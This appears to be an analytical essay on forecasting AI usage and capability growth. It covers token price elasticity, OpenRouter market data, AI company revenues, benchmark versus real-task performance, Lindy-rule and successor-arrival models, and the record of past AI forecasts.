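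Revenue is price times quantity, so it can understate growth in use when prices fall. If the price of a token drops by 80% and customers use six times as many tokens, revenue rises by only 20%, because 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If they use four times as many, revenue falls by 20%. Spending on light similarly fell in twentieth-century Britain while people used far more of it.

### Cheaper capability, steady prices

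The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen sharply. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. It reports that the lowest price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly 1,000-fold in two years.

Other estimates are lower. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 300-fold fall in about two years, from $30 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $0.10 in February 2025 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beats GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* estimates a fall of around 90% in GPT-4's first 16 months, which is equivalent to about 30-fold in two years. The estimates probably differ partly because they treat different models as equal to GPT-4. Demirer and colleagues used the cheapest model with a similar benchmark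 score, which may be worse than GPT-4 at things the benchmarks don't measure.

The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid, however, hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million tokens they sent and between $2 and $4 per million tokens the models generated. As old capability got cheaper, customers moved to better models for about the same price. On the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues used, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year. A forecaster who assumed that customers' prices would fall as fast as the price of GPT-4-level capability would greatly underestimate revenue.

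The price elasticity of demand determines whether lower prices raise or reduce total spending. If it is larger than 1 in size, spending rises because use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell the same open model, one that anyone can download and run, on the same day, and their preferred estimate of the elasticity is −1.11. At that elasticity, a seller that cuts its price by 80% multiplies its use by 5^1.11, or about six, as in the earlier example.

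But a seller that cuts its price wins customers from rivals, and this switching doesn't raise total use. The price elasticity of total use should therefore be smaller than that of a single seller, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's software, which often chooses the seller for customers, partly on price.

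Comparisons between different models show a far smaller response of use to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. At that elasticity, an 80% price cut would raise use by about 10%. This probably greatly underestimates the effect of a price cut, since expensive models are usually better and attract customers for that reason.

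Neither study measures how total use responds over several years, which matters most for a long-range forecast. A company may take a year to decide whether to build a product on AI, so its response to daily price changes is a poor guide to how much it will eventually use. Demirer and colleagues accept that the long-run response could be much stronger, and note that token use has grown enormously.

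### Old models lose their users within months

The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens that month. They had handled about 30% in September and none in February, because none of them had been released yet. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the leaders early in the year, had a negligible share by December.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one-for-one as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell very little. Users later moved from 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way, although many stayed with the older model. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, found that demand for an improved model settles within a few weeks.

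Use of a single model often rises and falls within months while total use grows. On OpenRouter, total use stayed close to its trend after nearly every major release in 2025. The main exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model from xAI. In terms of the Norton–Bass model, most releases moved existing users to a new generation without immediately adding many new users.

Better models could still contribute substantially to total growth. If companies release improved models every few weeks, the combined effect of the releases will look like a smooth trend instead of a series of jumps. Demirer and colleagues compared use in the days around each release, so their comparison would miss a developer who starts a new project six months later because models have become good enough.

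Turnover among models is probably slower outside OpenRouter. OpenRouter offers every model through one interface, which makes switching easy, and nearly half of its recent use is for programming, where customers adopt new models quickly. Its customers are also disproportionately young technology companies. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, about half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others used a single model for more than 90% of their work.

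### What the latest revenue figures measure

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's was about $17 billion, up about 47% from the second quarter. The totals are not directly comparable because, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes sales of its models through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

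AI companies also quote annualised revenue, which is recent revenue expressed as a yearly rate. OpenAI's version combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. It stood at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

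The Journal's sources largely blame the flat revenue on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model on 17 November, so customers had it for only the last two weeks of the period. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that a billing error also gave most users a discount at launch. OpenAI had been cutting prices too, so its customers may have used much more AI without paying more. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence that demand for AI has levelled off.

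Annualised figures can also mislead in the other direction. Gupta reports that OpenAI's advertising business reached a rate of $3 billion a year, but OpenAI calculated that from sales on a single day, Cyber Monday. The company's chief financial officer warned that it would take time for sales to hold steady at that rate.

Anthropic's slowdown is harder to dismiss because it covers a whole quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third. Even in dollars, the quarterly gain shrank from $6.9 billion to about $5.4 billion. The newsletter says demand for Anthropic's coding tool and other products may be nearing saturation. A logistic curve fitted to the three quarters levels off at about $19.5 billion a quarter, 15% above the latest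 figure.

Three data points are far too few to establish a ceiling, and 47% growth per quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. Competition is another possible cause, since OpenAI's price cuts and new models may have attracted customers who would otherwise have paid Anthropic. The next two or three quarters should help separate these explanations, especially if the companies publish how many tokens they sell.

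Counting customers would have left out much of Anthropic's growth. In September, its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Some of the revenue may not represent useful work for anyone outside the AI industry. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these probably include other AI companies training their models on the answers of Anthropic's models.

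Estimates for the whole market depend heavily on what they include. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview, Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. The Atlanta Fed (2026) puts AI spending by private American firms alone at about $280 billion for 2026. It asked firms how much they planned to spend per employee and multiplied the average by the number of private-sector employees. That average rose from $1,358 in 2025 to $2,068 in 2026. Firms may count many kinds of software and equipment as AI, which would help explain both the larger total and the slower growth.

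### When chips limit use

Use cannot grow faster than the capacity to supply it. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company was adding capacity to keep up with demand. Despite limited capacity, developers' use of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, grew three and a half times as fast in the first week as use of Gemini 3 had.

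In such a market, the number of tokens measures how much companies can supply and sets only a lower limit on demand. More capable models can slow the growth in completed tasks. If a company triples its computing capacity but its new model needs twice as much compute per task, it can complete only 1.5 times as many tasks. Customers may still be better off if the new tasks are more valuable, but a count of tasks would not show this.

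Companies have ordered far more computing capacity. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and about half of it falls due by 2030. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for this. Slow growth in AI use could therefore slow later gains in capability by leaving companies with less money for training.

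### Do capability trends predict useful work?

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compared benchmark-based forecasts with records of real research tasks inside two AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, so the gap would be wider without that adjustment.

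Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that goals in real workplaces can also change partway through a task. Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more, because a growing gap would make a forecast's growth rate wrong, while a constant one would delay the forecast by a fixed time.

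The same company's data also support the reply to Naam that success on real work is rising fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

METR's formula for time horizons can be used to compare the two arguments on one scale. The last two rows of this table come from fitting the formula to OpenAI's success rates, treating the two groups as tasks that take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

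| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2-fold |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original seven-month trend. The task length at 80% success barely grew, because agents became much better at long tasks but, on this curve, improved little on short ones. Naam can therefore be right that reliable work is progressing slowly, even though OpenAI's figures show rapid progress on work that agents complete about half the time. These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, because they come from a curve drawn through two points and extended to much shorter tasks.

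A forecast based on capability scores would have predicted faster progress. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, seven months at OpenAI's rate would make the horizon almost four times as long, compared with 1.3 times in the table. A forecaster can use the index to predict that agents will complete more real work, but should expect reliable performance to improve much more slowly than the index implies.

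The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If researchers delegated more monitoring and less coding, the average would rise even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of the gain. The average could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers have started to give them harder work.

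Agent work grew much faster than the success rate. In October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in one month. These figures measure effort and cost, and some of that effort produces nothing useful. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

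OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, to a separate question, 40% of its staff. Both questions were hypothetical, but answers like these show how much people value a service, which neither tokens nor revenue can measure.

### Growth without better models, and better models without growth

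If capability stopped improving, use could keep growing for years as more people adopted existing models. Suppose that a fifth of the eventual users have adopted a model, and that adoption follows a logistic curve with a growth rate k of 0.5 per year. Use would then grow almost fourfold in five years, even if each person's use stayed the same.

AI use has a lot of room to grow even without better models. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). On OpenRouter, the median token in December 2025 came from a model that scored 0.44 on the index used by Demirer and colleagues, while the best model scored above 0.7. At its 2025 pace, the median would take almost two years to reach 0.7. Cheaper computing could also make existing models worth using for tasks where they now cost too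 much. But this growth has a limit, because a model that never improves can do only a fixed range of tasks.

Use can also stall while capability grows, because many customers don't need a better model. On OpenRouter, the models people used for translation had an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.51 for programming. If a cheap model already translates well enough, these customers have little reason to buy more translation when a new model is better at mathematics.

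The time people spend checking can also keep use from growing. Suppose that a job takes a person three hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and that the person does the job from scratch if the attempt has failed. If the agent's chance of success is p, delegating the job takes this long on average:

1 + 3(1 − p) hours

Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an AI agent's attempt takes one hour. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, delegating the task takes the person 3.3 hours on average, including the time to do it themselves when the agent fails. Doubling the success rate to 46% cuts the average to 2.6 hours, so delegation starts to save time. If checking took two hours, the same improvement wouldn't make delegation worthwhile, because the agent would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. Capability could therefore double without any increase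 in use, and then a small further improvement could cause use to rise suddenly.

Faster checking can have the same effect as a better model. If an automatic test cut the checking time from two hours to ten minutes, the agent would need to succeed only about 6% of the time. Programmers often have such tests, which may help explain why they adopted agents early. For work that only an expert can judge, use may depend more on how quickly people can check the results than on the next rise in a capability index.

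## How should a forecast allow for a successor that does not yet exist?

Any forecast of AI more than a few years ahead depends partly on techniques that nobody has invented yet. A forecaster can estimate how likely such a technique is to arrive in time to keep growth going, even without being able to describe it.

The simplest method ignores causes. Scott Alexander argues on his blog Astral Codex Ten that someone with no model of what drives a trend should use the Lindy rule and expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He counts AI's current growth from 2019, so in 2026 he would expect about seven more years.

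### The Lindy rule

One derivation comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who used the same reasoning in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) to estimate how long humanity will survive. Suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is t years old will last at least s more years only if that fraction is t/(t + s) or less, so:

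chance of at least s more years = t/(t + s)

After seven years of growth, the chance of at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that growth ends within two years is 22%, as Alexander says. The chance of at least seven more years is 50%, so seven is the median. The chance of at least 63 more years is 10%, and the probabilities fall so slowly that the mean number of further years is infinite.

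Alexander's claim that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it already has is true only of the median. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that making the mean equal the trend's age requires a different rule, in which the chance that a trend of age t lasts at least s more years is the square of t/(t + s). For a seven-year-old trend, this rule lowers the median to about three more years and raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%.

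For forecasts less than seven years ahead, the Lindy rule's median forecast is that the trend continues unbroken. If capability doubles every year until growth stops for good, the rule gives a 58% chance that it will still be doubling in five years, so the median is 32 times today's level. The mean is about 21.5 times today's level.

### What the rule leaves out

The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the idea of a random moment. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) explains that, on average, half of all the things in progress at any time are in the first half of their lives. But once we know how old something is, its chances of surviving longer depend on how long such things usually last. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs from people in his department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten. Caves would win if the dog died before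 reaching twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, so by his own rule he could expect to gain $3,000. He declined, and by June 2008 all six dogs had died without reaching twice their 1999 age.

Gott also tested the rule, and *Space Longevity* reports that his 95% range was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993. But he included every leader, however long each had served, and the rule is bound to work on average for such a group. Ord shows that if we guess every year of a person's life that they will live as long again as they already have, half the guesses will be too high and half too low, even though the guesses for babies and the elderly are absurd. Someone forecasting AI has a single trend of known age, so the rule's accuracy across a group doesn't show that it will be accurate for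 that trend.

Caves accepts the rule when nothing is known about how long a phenomenon might last, but we do know something about how long AI trends can last. The Lindy rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 26% chance of lasting another 20 years. A company's spending on compute can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for that long, because it would far exceed the world's economic output. Capability could keep growing in some other way, but a forecaster has to think about causes to judge how likely that is.

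The answer also depends on when the trend began. In a second essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander dates the start of modern deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to 2010.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Alexander's starting point, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

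Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. Growth sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, so his method best supports the last row. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the next change, which could be another acceleration.

Alexander prefers causal models where they exist. He uses the rule mainly to challenge people who predict an imminent plateau without such a model. It works well for that but is much weaker as a standalone forecast.

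### Modelling the successor's arrival

A forecaster can instead treat the end of current growth and the arrival of a successor as separate events. Suppose capability doubles every year, then stalls after two years at 4 times today's level. From then on, a successor that restores yearly doubling arrives at a constant rate r of 0.25 a year, which makes the average wait four years. The chance that none has arrived w years after the stall is:

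exp(−r·w)

Year five is three years after the stall, so there is a 47% chance that no successor has arrived and capability is still at 4. If one arrives w years after the stall, capability has 3 − w years to grow and reaches 4 · 2^(3 − w), which is 16 when w is 1.

There is a 50% chance that the successor arrives within ln(2)/0.25, or 2.77 years. That leaves time for only a little growth, so the median is about 4.7. For the mean, we weight each possible outcome by its probability:

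mean = 4 · exp(−3r) + ∫₀³ r · exp(−r·w) · 4 · 2^(3 − w) dw

The first term covers the case with no successor and contributes 1.9. The second contributes 8.0, so the mean is about 9.9. A permanent plateau would give 4, and an unbroken trend would give 32. The most likely outcome is therefore no growth since the stall, but the mean is more than twice the plateau level because an early successor adds so much.

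By year ten, the chance that no successor has arrived falls to 14% and the median rises to about 150, compared with 1,024 if the trend had continued unbroken. In this model, a successor restores the old growth rate but does not recover the growth lost before it arrived.

The results for year five depend heavily on the arrival rate:

| Arrivals per year | Average wait | Chance of no successor by year 5 | Median level | Mean level |
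|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 86% | 4 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 74% | 4 | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 47% | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 22% | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 year | 5% | 20 | 19 |

The date when the search begins matters just as much. The table assumes that no successor can arrive before growth stalls. If one could arrive at any time from today, at the same rate of 0.25, there would be a 39% chance that it would be ready before the stall, in which case growth would never stop. The median and the mean would both be about 19. This assumption is closer to what happened with reasoning models, which arrived while pretraining was still improving. If a successor that arrives after the stall takes a year to affect the best systems, the median drops to 4 and the mean to 6.

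### Choosing the arrival rate

The rate of past landmarks gives a rough starting point. Alexander's second essay lists six on the way to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. Counting the four landmarks in the 16 years since 2010 gives a rate of 0.25 a year, while counting all six over about 70 years gives 0.09 a year. The first rate is higher because its count starts at a landmark and leaves out the 43 years before it, when the list has none.

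Four events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. A true rate of 0.1 a year would produce four or more landmarks in 16 years about 8% of the time, and a true rate of 0.5 would produce four or fewer about 10% of the time. Neither rate is easy to rule out, and the model's median is 4 with the first and 12 with the second.

The rate is lower if only a large breakthrough can restart growth. The transformer is nine years old, so by the Lindy rule Alexander gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years, or a rate of about 0.1 per year. He expects a shorter wait because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast. He also expects that if progress stalled, companies would try the ideas they already have and resume growth within months. The stall would then hardly matter, but this assumes one of those ideas works. Engineers also had ideas for faster aircraft in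 the 1970s, and nobody has broken the jet speed record since.

Comparisons with other fields can help when a technology's own history is short. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains how Tom Davidson used such comparisons in 2021 to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task people can. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success next year after n years of failure. By that rule, the field's founders in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten, which is far too high.

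Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-year chance, p, based on how long it took to develop other ambitious technologies and to prove mathematical conjectures. His central value was about 1 in 300. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is:

v/(v/p + n)

The number v sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. If p is 1%, then 100 years of failure cut the chance to 0.5% when v is 1, but only to 0.9% when v is 10.

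Davidson also measured the search for AGI in research effort and in computing power instead of years. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% using years, 8% using research effort and 15% using compute. The estimates are five years old, but the choice of measure also matters when forecasting a successor. If breakthroughs depend on the amount of research, they should arrive faster as the field grows, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same pace.

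Forecasters can also use known research candidates as evidence. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman betting that researchers will find a design as big an improvement on the transformer as the transformer was on the LSTM. It also cites mathematical proofs that some of the transformer's worst weaknesses are part of its design, so more data or compute can't remove them. The proofs give researchers a clear target, but neither they nor Altman's bet helps much in estimating when a successor will arrive. A prototype that already beats the transformer at small scale would be a much better reason to raise the arrival rate.

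Converting an expert forecast into an arrival rate for a successor requires care, because the rate depends on the period the forecast covers. In *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 19 people gave a combined 98% chance that transformers would still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The remaining 2% would imply an arrival rate below 0.01 a year if it covered the whole period since the question opened in May 2024, but about 0.24 a year if it covered only the final month. The question is also too narrow, because it asks only whether a new design will replace transformers. Reasoning models sped up growth in 2024, but they are transformers, so someone watching only for a new design would have missed them.

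A forecaster needs to ask experts a conditional question: if growth stalls, how long will it take to resume? AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But about a year earlier, they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions.

### When the rate itself is unknown

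A forecaster who can't settle on one rate can use several. Suppose rates of 0.1 and 0.5 seem equally likely. The chance of no successor in the first three years after a stall is then 48%, the average of the two chances in the table. If three years pass without a successor, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 77%, and the chance of no successor in the next three years rises to 62%. The forecaster should become more pessimistic as the stall continues, even though the true rate has not changed.

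Ord shows that this reasoning leads back to the Lindy rule. If every constant rate between zero and some maximum is equally likely, the chance of waiting at least s more years after t years without success approaches t/(t + s) as t grows. The rule can therefore follow from not knowing the rate, without assuming that the forecast is made at a random moment. But it eventually fails if the rate can't be close to zero, and evidence about the rate gives a better forecast.

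### Combining forecasts

Forecasters who disagree about whether growth will stall can combine their views by giving each a weight. Suppose they give 40% to an unbroken trend, 40% to the arrival model with a rate of 0.25, and 20% to a permanent plateau after two years. In year five, capability then has a 40% chance of being 32 times today's level, a 39% chance of being 4 times today's level, and a 21% chance of being in between. The median is about 14 and the mean about 17.5, but most of the probability is at the two extremes, so it is better to plan for both of them than for the mean.

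Forethought's *Broad Timelines* similarly argues that because experts have disagreed for years about when AGI will arrive, most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing a side. Even a crowd's average forecast can change a lot. On Metaculus, the average went from about 50 years away to about 5 years away within five years.

Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy. In a tournament for AI forecasting programs in autumn 2025, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals, though the company sells team forecasts.

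The choice of forecasters also matters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI programs with ten professional forecasters on a scale where zero is a tie. The ten best programs together scored −0.26, but all 274 together scored −12.08. It is hard to pick the best forecasters for successors, because breakthroughs are so rare that nobody has a long record of predicting them. Combining more forecasts also helps less when they share the same data, as many recent AI forecasts do.

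### How well have people forecast AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, even though superforecasters have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months typically took six to 18 months.

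Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes.

| Quantity and target date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
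| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027 scenario) | About $65 billion |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

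Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. A move from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a move from 10% to 20%.

Other forecasters did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark where the result was 82%, and 88% on a programming benchmark where the result was 81%. Their largest error was on the combined revenue of three AI companies, which reached $30.4 billion when they had predicted $16 billion. They were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities,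 since half of them expected it to outperform people at every task by 2030. They greatly overestimated how much AI would worry the American public.

These results are good evidence that many people were too cautious about AI in 2025 and 2026. They are much weaker evidence that high forecasts will be right next time, because a period of fast growth rewards anyone who forecasts high. Suppose growth actually stalls in one of every four 18-month periods. One forecaster always gives continued growth a 100% chance, and another gives it 75%. We score each by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

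| Forecaster | Score if growth continues | Score if growth stalls | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The second forecaster has exactly the right probabilities and does better on average in the long run, but still loses in three periods out of four. Todd's 18 months are one such period. Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much, because they tend to rise together when AI improves.

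Timing also favours high forecasts, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low as soon as the actual figure passes it but can't be proved too high until the year is over. When Todd wrote in October, his forecast of $225 billion in revenue looked too optimistic but had not yet been proved wrong.

### Objections from history

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the strongest claim that successors will keep arriving. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that the next one always builds on it and grows more steeply, so overall progress stays exponential. He extends this "Law of Accelerating Returns" back to the Big Bang. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) compare today's AI forecasts with earlier ones and object that such arguments treat a pattern in past data as bound to continue.

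In 1904, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a general law of accelerating progress. He later applied it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction failed, even though coal use has grown enormously since then.

Forecasts of a plateau have failed in the same way. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption that levelled off at about 72% of the population, though he warned that the figure was only notional. Adoption in the United States has reached about 92% and is still rising. Fisher and Severini argue that both kinds of curve assume what they are supposed to explain, because the data don't show whether a future event will change the trend.

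They suggest thinking of progress as a contest between bottlenecks and the innovations that overcome them. Growth slows if bottlenecks multiply faster, stays steady if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations come faster. This is a useful way to organise the question, but a forecast requires estimates of both rates. Many of the economists they cite think bottlenecks are multiplying faster, because research in many fields now takes far more effort for the same progress.

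The rate at which successors arrive depends partly on what people decide. When companies and governments believe powerful AI is inevitable, they race to build it first and fund more research, which brings successors sooner. A decision to slow down would delay them. A forecaster who uses a rate of 0.25, based on the years since 2010, assumes that people will keep funding and permitting this research about as readily as they have since then.
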